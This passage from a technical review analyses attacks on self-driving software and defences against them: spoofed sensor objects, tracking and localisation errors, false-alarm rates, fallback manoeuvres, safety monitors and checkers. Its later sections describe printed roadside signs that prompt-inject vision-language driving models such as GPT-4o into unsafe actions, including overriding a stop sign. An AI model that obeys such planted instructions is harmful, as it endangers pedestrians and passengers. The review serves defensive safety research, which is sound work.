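The third property is **distance**. An object must seem close to the car's path to cause hard braking, but nearby objects are the hardest to fake because they return many LiDAR points and fill a large part of the camera image. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to inject an object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR with a robust detector.

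Two experts drew each graph by hand and then reconciled their versions. Fifteen other specialists reviewed a sample, and at least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every point, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs handle uncertainty. The survey is therefore a good guide to what can block an attack, but not to how often attacks would succeed.

### What Apollo's smoothing blocks

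Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a prediction model and treat the result as a complete driving system. Real driving software contains extra rules that can defeat an attack. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's recorded path before predicting its movement, and may make no prediction for an object moving too slowly. Earlier attacks succeeded against a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings.

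Zhang and colleagues apply this to an attack in which objects placed around a parked car disturb its detected position. The prediction model then forecasts that the parked car will pull out, and the victim vehicle brakes hard to give way. The attack should fail in Apollo, because the software would not predict movement for a stationary car.

Smoothing reduces the false speed caused by errors in detected position. If a parked car's detected position jumps by 0.3 metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the car seems to move at 3 metres per second. Measured over a full second, the same jump gives only 0.3 metres per second, well below walking pace. However, smoothing also delays the response when a parked car does pull out.

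### What tracking and prediction amplify

Tracking and prediction can also make an error worse. A false vehicle in a side road 40 metres ahead is no immediate danger, but if it moves steadily towards the junction, the prediction program may expect it to be in the way three seconds later, when a car travelling at 50 km/h would arrive. The car may then brake hard for an object that never came near it. Zhang and colleagues consider this attack more practical than placing a false object directly in front of the car, though the attacker has to keep the movement convincing over many frames.

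They demonstrated two other forms of amplification on recorded nuScenes drives. In the first, they changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle". The tracker handles the two classes separately, so it started a new track. After half a second, it deleted the original track, along with the car's recorded movements. The new track was still too short for the prediction model to use, so the software had no forecast for a car it had detected in every frame. At ten frames a second, the attacker would need to maintain the wrong label for only about five frames.

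The second demonstration shifted the vehicle's own estimated position by less than a metre. Such an error shifts every other vehicle on the car's map by the same amount. If the error is e(t), another vehicle's apparent velocity is

v′ = v + de/dt

A constant position error leaves the estimated velocity of other vehicles unchanged. But if the error grows from zero to half a metre in half a second, every other vehicle seems to gain 1 metre per second, and a three-second forecast is wrong by about 3 metres. In the demonstration, the prediction model forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

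Both results are proofs of concept. The team changed the data in software and did not connect a planner, so they did not show that a car would brake or crash.

The survey also notes that nobody in its 121 papers had tried using false sensor data to create the kind of roadside object that PlanFuzz used. The false boxes would not have to be in the car's lane, so the attacker could be less precise. A defence that checks only objects in the car's path would miss them.

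### Whether to obey a warning

When a defence warns that the obstacle ahead may be false, the car risks a crash if it ignores the obstacle. But if it stops for every doubtful obstacle, an attacker can stop the car at will.

Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, C the cost of a crash and S the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when pC is greater than (1 − p)S, or

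p > S/(S + C)

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that the road is blocked is above about 0.1%. An attacker therefore only has to leave the software slightly less than 99.9% sure that the road is clear, and doesn't need a convincing false object to do that.

Robots face the same problem. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes how short spoken safety alerts can halt a robot controlled by a language model. Filtering out words such as "stop" would defeat the attack but also block genuine warnings.

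The value of S depends on where the car stops. A stop in an empty car park does almost no harm, while one on a motorway exit or outside a fire station could lead to deaths. An attacker can choose the place, so a planner that uses the average value of S will underestimate the harm.

### What a false-alarm rate means on the road

At ten frames a second, a detector processes 36,000 frames an hour. If it raised a false alarm in one frame in 10,000 and the car stopped at every alarm, the car would stop needlessly about every 17 minutes. Limiting needless stops to one per 1,000 hours would require a false-alarm rate of one in 36 million frames.

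A car can come closer to this target by waiting for a second frame before it reacts. If errors were independent, two false alarms in a row would have a probability of

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

which is one needless stop in about 2,800 hours. But whatever causes a false alarm, such as a shiny panel, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If just one false alarm in 100 lasts into the next frame, the car stops every 28 hours. Each extra frame also costs 1.4 metres at 50 km/h if the obstacle is real.

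Even the target rate might be too high for a large fleet. A thousand cars each driving ten hours a day would together make ten needless stops a day. If a real attack occurred once in a million hours, the fleet would have 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and staff reviewing the alarms would soon expect them all to be false.

Showing that a defence meets the target also takes a lot of driving. As a rule of thumb, if no false alarm occurs in T hours, the true rate is below 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one per 1,000 hours would therefore take 3,000 hours without a false alarm, or 125 days of continuous driving for one car.

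### Slowing, stopping and pulling over

The car has options between ignoring a warning and stopping abruptly. They differ in what they require and in what an attacker can gain by triggering them.

| Response | What it requires | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Enough distance to check again | A delayed journey |
| Stopping in the lane | Working brakes and steering | A blocked road at a chosen place |
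| Pulling over | A reliable position and a free space at the roadside | A car out of service, or one steered by false data |
| Remote help | A network connection and available staff | A backlog that delays other cars |
| Independent monitor | Data that the attack has not corrupted | Needless braking, if the monitor can be deceived |

Slowing is the least disruptive response to a doubtful obstacle. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 7 metres from 30 km/h. The slower car also has more time to collect sensor data before it must either stop or continue. Gentle slowing is less likely to cause a rear-end collision than the sudden stops in the mirror tests described earlier.

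Stopping in the lane and pulling over to the side of the road are both minimal-risk manoeuvres, and Apollo 7.0 has a separate routine for each. Pulling over keeps the road clear, but the car must steer towards the kerb using data that may be false. If an attacker has shifted the car's satellite-derived position, stopping in the lane may be safer. The lane-marking defence LD³ does this.

A car must also be able to drive on afterwards. According to Kim and colleagues' map of Apollo's routines, a car can leave either emergency routine only through another routine called "park and go", which returns it from the roadside to traffic. Their tests covered the start of both emergency routines but not the move to "park and go".

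### Remote help during a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). No one had attacked the cars, but the power cut tested stopping as a fallback, which many designs depend on.

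Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was small.

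Waymo does not say how many requests it received or how many staff were on duty, but such a backlog grows quickly. If ten people can each answer 60 requests an hour and 900 arrive in an hour, 300 are still waiting at the end of it. A car that joins the queue at that point waits half an hour.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks failed too. A car without a connection cannot send a request for help. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who handle each car separately may not notice that one has to move before the next can.

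Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back in stages. It has since started giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This information might also help against attacks, because a single light that seems dark when there is no power cut is more suspicious than a district of dark lights.

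Remote help can fail on a single car as well. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking the road. Remote staff intervened twice but made things worse, and the delay lasted more than ten minutes. The car's display showed the cones correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect that the planner was at fault.

An attacker could try to cause a similar backlog by making many cars request help at once. This would take more than one roadside device, unless the attacker found a busy place where every passing car had the same problem. A company can limit the damage by letting its cars do something safe while they wait, such as pulling over, instead of blocking the junction.

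### Smoke and the opposite mistake

A car can also be too slow to stop. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in the United States came upon heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, with no cones blocking the way. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Remote staff then guided it out in reverse. Zoox reported the event to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

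According to the filing, the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox sent an update to all 105 affected vehicles on 15 July. It reports no injuries and no other event of this kind, but does not say which sensors or programs failed.

In this single incident, involving one car, remote help worked, but only after the car had entered the scene. The car had not detected the danger before then, so nothing triggered a request for help. Similarly, a removal attack that hid an obstacle without raising an alarm would not trigger a request.

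A week before the update, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Some cars had driven into emergency scenes, while others had blocked ambulances and firefighters. A planner that stops more readily might keep cars out of emergency scenes but block responders more often.

### An independent safety monitor

A safety monitor is a separate program that checks the planner's output and can override it. Its rules can be much simpler than the planner's. For example, a car at speed v with an obstacle at distance d must brake at

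a = v²/(2d)

to stop in time. At 50 km/h and 20 metres, that is 4.8 metres per second squared. A monitor could compare this figure with the planned braking and step in if the plan is too weak.

Autoware Universe could benefit from such a check. In most of the collisions in one of the October 2026 tests, it reacted within 1.5 seconds but braked at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, however hard it needed to brake. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h takes 193 metres to stop.

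Zhang and colleagues expect checks on the planner and controller to work better against large or lasting errors than against subtle ones. A monitor that uses the planner's list of objects will accept the same false wall. The monitor needs its own sensor, such as a radar that would not react to a false LiDAR wall, or at least its own way of processing the data.

Zoox has a simple monitor of this kind, a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) mentions it in connection with cars that could lose track of a person right next to them. The system is useful because it does not depend on tracking the person, but it can respond only after a collision.

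A monitor that can only add braking will prevent some crashes, but its false alarms add to the planner's. If the planner and the monitor each cause one needless stop per 1,000 hours, for different reasons, the car makes two needless stops in that time. To prevent needless stops, the monitor would have to be able to cancel the planner's braking, and doing so by mistake could cause a crash.

When a car has already stopped, the monitor could safely take a more modest step and let it creep forward at walking pace if the lane ahead has been empty for a minute. At that speed, the car can stop within about 20 centimetres once it brakes. Creeping forward would free a car stuck between two cardboard boxes, provided the planner accepts a smaller safety distance at low speed. To detect that it is stuck, a real car could run the same check as Kim and colleagues' tool, which flags a simulated car that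 stays still for too long.

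## Driving models that go from sensor data to a planned path

The safety monitor in the previous section checks a planner that works from a list of objects. An end-to-end driving model produces such a list only as a by-product, if at all, so developers rely more on training and on a second system that checks the planned path.

### How an end-to-end model differs from a pipeline

UniAD and VAD are research models that later studies often use for comparison. Both take images from six cameras and output the car's path for the next three seconds. UniAD has five parts, for tracking, mapping, predicting movement, predicting which areas other road users will occupy, and planning.

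This resembles Autoware's pipeline, but the parts exchange different data. Autoware's tracker publishes a readable list of objects, while UniAD's tracking part passes on learned numbers that only the rest of the network can interpret. VAD represents roads and road users as vectors and has no clear boundaries between its parts.

Developers also train the parts together. An error in the final path changes the weights of the whole network, including the part that tracks pedestrians. The network can therefore learn to keep details that a fixed list would leave out, such as which way a pedestrian is facing.

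A vision-language driving model adds a language model trained on large amounts of text and images, which should help in situations that rarely appear in driving data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where the language model can prompt the car to turn round. Some of these models also write out their reasoning before they give a path.

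### What is on the road in 2026

Waymo's driverless cars use a model that developers can train end to end but that still produces readable objects and road layouts. A fast part combines camera, LiDAR and radar data, while a slower vision-language part interprets unusual scenes. The full model is too big for a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control. A misleading sign might therefore affect a Waymo car's route more easily than its steering.

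NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses an end-to-end model for the main driving task and runs a conventional safety system in parallel. NVIDIA says its vision-language model, Alpamayo, is deployed in the end-to-end part of DRIVE AV, but does not specify which cars have it.

Other companies rely more heavily on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, and describes Tesla's system as camera-only.

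### What defenders lose and gain

A filter that cleans raw sensor data, such as MirrorGuard, can still run before an end-to-end model, but checks between modules are harder to keep. If software deletes a phantom car from Autoware's object list, the planner ignores the phantom. Deleting it from UniAD's readable output would not have the same effect, because its planner uses the underlying numbers. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on automated vehicles, says that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers approve each part separately and combine the results.

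On the other hand, developers can train the whole network to reduce the error that matters most, the one in the path. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, made the first attempt to do this against attacks. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

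where f is the model, x is the camera input, y is the correct output and L is the error. The inner step searches for the noise δ, up to a set size, that causes the largest error. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

The team added noise to the camera images and to the numbers passed between modules. They set L to the combined error of all the modules, because noise aimed at one module's task does not necessarily make the final path worse. They also adjusted each module's share of L during training so that none dominated.

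The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths on nuScenes. The attack is the strongest of the six white-box attacks the team tried.

| Model | No attack, before training | No attack, after | Attack, before | Attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.08 | 1.28 | 2.55 | 1.78 |
| VAD | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

The training reduced UniAD's average error by 0.77 metres under attack but increased it by 0.20 metres without one. For VAD, it reduced the error by only 0.11 metres under attack and increased it by 0.35 metres without one. The training would lower UniAD's overall average error only if the car were under attack more than 21% of the time, and VAD's only if it were under attack more than 76% of the time. Average error is a poor measure of safety, since one crash matters more than many small deviations, but VAD's result is still a poor trade-off.

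The VAD figures are also questionable. Zhang and colleagues write that training cut VAD's error by 0.58 metres, but the largest reduction in their white-box results is 0.11 metres. Under one attack, the trained model's error was 0.89 metres, lower than its error of 1.08 metres with no attack.

Training UniAD took three days on eight data-centre graphics cards. The trained models resisted three adaptive attacks, though less well when the attack targeted each module's own task. The main tests all altered digital images or the model's internal numbers, which is very different from putting a patch beside a road.

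### A closed-loop test with corrupted cameras

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) corrupted the camera images of two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, but left their LiDAR data untouched. Each model drove the same 1,130-metre route through heavy traffic in the CARLA simulator. The team simulated blur caused by sound, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and faint ghost objects added to the image data.

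The driving score is

score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed. P starts at 1, and each violation multiplies it by a penalty, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. Two collisions with vehicles on a completed route therefore give a score of 36.

| Camera disturbance | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
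| Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Stronger ghost objects in every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| Severe strips in every frame | 0.26 | 60 |
| Severe strips in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Under constant blur, Transfuser completed 65% of the route and incurred penalties equivalent to about 12 collisions with vehicles. Working LiDAR did not prevent this, which fits the earlier evidence that fusion models can depend heavily on cameras. Even blur in every 11th frame, about twice a second, cut Transfuser's score to 36.

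A model can score low because it barely moves, even if it does not drive dangerously. With severe strips in every frame, Transfuser committed no violations but covered only 0.26% of the route, or about three metres. A driverless taxi that failed this way would block the road rather than crash.

The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. The study covers one route, and some attacks improved Interfuser's score, which rose from 74.2 without an attack to 100 with moderate strips in every frame. Only the collapse under constant blur is large and consistent enough to support a firm conclusion about both models.

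The team also built a detector that compares three overlapping camera views across two successive frames. It takes 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card and classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But the team had trained it on the same three attacks and did not test it against an adaptive attacker. With no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, the rule of thumb from the previous section (3 divided by the number of trials) gives a possible false-alarm rate of up to 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that could mean about 120 false alarms an hour.

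### Written signs that give orders

An attacker can also steer a vision-language model with written instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed a vehicle's camera printed or digital signs that told the vehicle what to do. The attacker could query the model but did not know its weights. A program searched for wording and colours that would work across many images of a scene, so the attacker did not need to know exactly what the camera would record.

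The first driving experiment used DriveLM, a method in which a vision-language model answers a series of questions about six camera images and then selects an action. The team ran it with two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, on still street images from nuScenes. They counted an attack as successful if the model selected the attacker's intended action.

On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the action the attacker wanted in 82% of cases with a sign and 2% without one. InternVL chose it in 51% of cases with a sign and 33% without one, so the attack affected it much less. In one example, GPT-4o changed its answer from braking to turning left while pedestrians were crossing. In another, the attacker's sign overrode a real stop sign.

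For the physical test, the team placed a small robot car behind another one. The correct command was to stop. They put a printed sign either on or beside the car in front, and varied the lighting and positions.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the robot in front | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

These rates are based on the commands the models gave in response to photographs from the robot's camera. The team define success as a command that makes the robot move forward and collide, but report no count of collisions. The experiment is good evidence that a printed sign can change a model's decision, but weaker evidence about how often a moving car would crash, because a car would receive new images as it approached and might change its decision.

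The result is more worrying because, in one test, GPT-4o's written answer identified the obstacle and warned that driving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

### Why words are harder to defend against than patterns

A pixel-pattern attack works because a network misinterprets the pattern, and a defence such as AdROD can try to correct the error. When the attack uses a written sign, the camera records real words and the model reads them correctly. In an ensemble, every model that can read may give the same wrong answer. LiDAR does not contradict the camera, because the sign is physically there.

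A sign's wording also matters more than its exact appearance. In tests where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, signs with effective wording in plain colours succeeded in 66% of cases with GPT-4o. Also optimising the colours raised this to 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English worked too in the team's examples, so a filter would need to recognise more than a few English phrases.

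Burbano and colleagues found pixel patches much weaker in a comparison on a drone-landing task, where a patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in only 10% of cases, but that test used a different language model. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language driving models with patches on a simulated bus shelter and billboard. The models recommended the attacker's unsafe action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without a patch. The errors lasted six to eight sampled frames, or three to four seconds, which is too long for a filter that removes only momentary errors. Defenders therefore have to deal with both patterns and words.

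Removing all text from camera images would keep written commands from reaching the driving model, but the car could miss a diversion sign or a road worker's handwritten board. Authentication works in a home, where a device can learn whose orders to accept, but anyone may need to direct traffic on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its current situation.

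Text that reaches a model through a digital channel is easier to clean than text on a roadside sign. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) scrambled letters and capitals in the written instructions given to Alpamayo, as a faulty speech-recognition system might. In simulated drives based on 50 recorded clips, this pushed the car measurably off its expected path in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with version 1.5. A simple program that corrected the text cut the success rate of attacks on the model's reasoning from 84% to 43%. Spelling correction would not help against a command on a roadside sign, because it would only make the command clearer.

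### Whether broader training will solve the problem

Supporters of end-to-end driving expect models to become robust as they learn from more varied data. Waymo partly agrees and has replaced many specialised programs with a few large models because it found that data was a better guide than "brittle human priors".

*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. One of its models, DriveBase+, was trained on images with added corruptions. It scored 91.27 out of 100 on clean images and an average of 90.78 under five corruptions, including blur. Under seven corruptions absent from its training, it still averaged 89.66. Training may therefore be able to largely correct Transfuser's collapse under blur.

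Judging the field by older models also makes it look worse than it is. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) lists closed-loop driving scores of 45.81 for UniAD and 42.35 for VAD, compared with 86.97 for a newer model. The newer model learned from a better simulated driver, which supports the case for better data. But a higher score in ordinary traffic does not show that a model can resist an attack.

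More training data does not always help, even without a sensor attack. *RiskStage* (2026) added synthetic dangerous traffic situations to the training data of several models. The collision rate of one model, VAD, stayed between 19.5% and 21.4% in such situations for every mixture of data, compared with about 2% in ordinary scenes. VAD may be too limited to benefit from the added data, so this result is weak evidence about much larger models.

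Attackers also search for whatever the training missed. Unlike natural fog, an adversarial patch can be tailored to the model's weaknesses. Better text recognition may even make a model more vulnerable to attacks that use written signs. Burbano and colleagues attribute the attack's greater success on new images with GPT-4o to this ability. Training specifically for driving might counter this, since Alpamayo mostly ignored the correctly spelled malicious instructions that Teymoorianfard and colleagues gave it. Broad training will probably make cars much better at coping with dirt, blur and bad weather, but there is little evidence yet that it will stop a determined attacker.

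### A checker beside the learned driver

Waymo and NVIDIA both add a second system to the learned one. Waymo's validation layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. NVIDIA's second system is conventional, with its own perception and planning software. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo.

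Some of these checks are simple. A car at speed v on a curve of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of

a = v²/r

Taking a curve with a radius of 20 metres at 50 km/h requires a lateral acceleration of about 9.6 metres per second squared, close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. A checker can reject such a path whatever reasoning the model outputs. It should also reject a path through pedestrians, even if the model is following a command written on a sign. Checkers are especially promising against written commands because these leave the people and vehicles visible in the sensor data.

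The checker cannot safely rely on the model's own explanation. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak link between changes in Alpamayo's reasoning and changes in its path, so the model can give a sensible explanation alongside a bad path.

Like the safety monitor, a checker needs data that the attack has not corrupted. The chance that an unsafe path gets through is

P(driver fails) × P(checker misses the error, given that the driver fails)

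Suppose an attack makes the driving model plan an unsafe path 80% of the time. If the checker misses 1% of those paths, an unsafe path gets through 0.8% of the time. If the attack uses a patch that hides a pedestrian from both the model and the checker, and the checker misses 60% of the unsafe paths, the figure rises to 48%. This is the common-cause failure described earlier, with one patch causing two programs in the same car to fail.

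Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but does not say whether the layer has its own sensors or perception software. In Waymo's 2025 description, the model that generates the paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation", and its list of objects supports the safety checks. The model and the validation layer may therefore share some errors. The validation layer also uses AI, so parts of it could have their own weaknesses.

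NVIDIA's second system has separate perception software, which makes it more independent. But RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the demonstration car had no LiDAR. Two programs can interpret the same camera image differently, but if glare completely hides a pedestrian in that image, neither can detect the pedestrian from it.

A checker's usefulness also depends on what it may veto. A rule against collisions will not stop a needless halt or a legal turn down the wrong street. After a veto, the car still needs another path, or a fallback manoeuvre that does not depend on the corrupted data. According to RoboHorizon, NVIDIA's car chooses between the paths from its two systems and usually takes the AI's.

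Newer driving models score possible paths before choosing one, and *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked that scoring step. On one recorded drive, a patch raised the collision rate of two models from 16.7% to 33.3%. These percentages fit a test of 12 scenes, so the increase may be only two collisions per model.

Strict rules can also make a car too cautious. Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its actions, and Sahu and colleagues credit the controller with Interfuser's smaller losses under attack. They also blame it for needless stops, because of which Interfuser completed only 74% of the route before time ran out in normal driving. The comparison with Transfuser is suggestive at best, because the two models differ in other ways.

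Neither company says how much computing its checker needs. Comparing 30 points on a path with 100 objects takes only 3,000 distance calculations, which is trivial for a car's computer. Finding those objects independently takes far more computing. By the earlier estimate, even a small detector running on 14 cameras would use about 13% of a Thor chip. RoboHorizon reports that both of NVIDIA's systems ran on a single Orin chip in the demonstration, so a second system does not necessarily need a second computer. But if they share a chip, one hardware fault could stop both.

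Developers could measure how independent a checker is from the driving model by giving both the same attacked sensor data and counting how many of the model's unsafe paths the checker lets through. They should test written signs, patches and blur separately, because a checker that blocks nearly every path caused by a false sign may still miss a pedestrian hidden by a patch.
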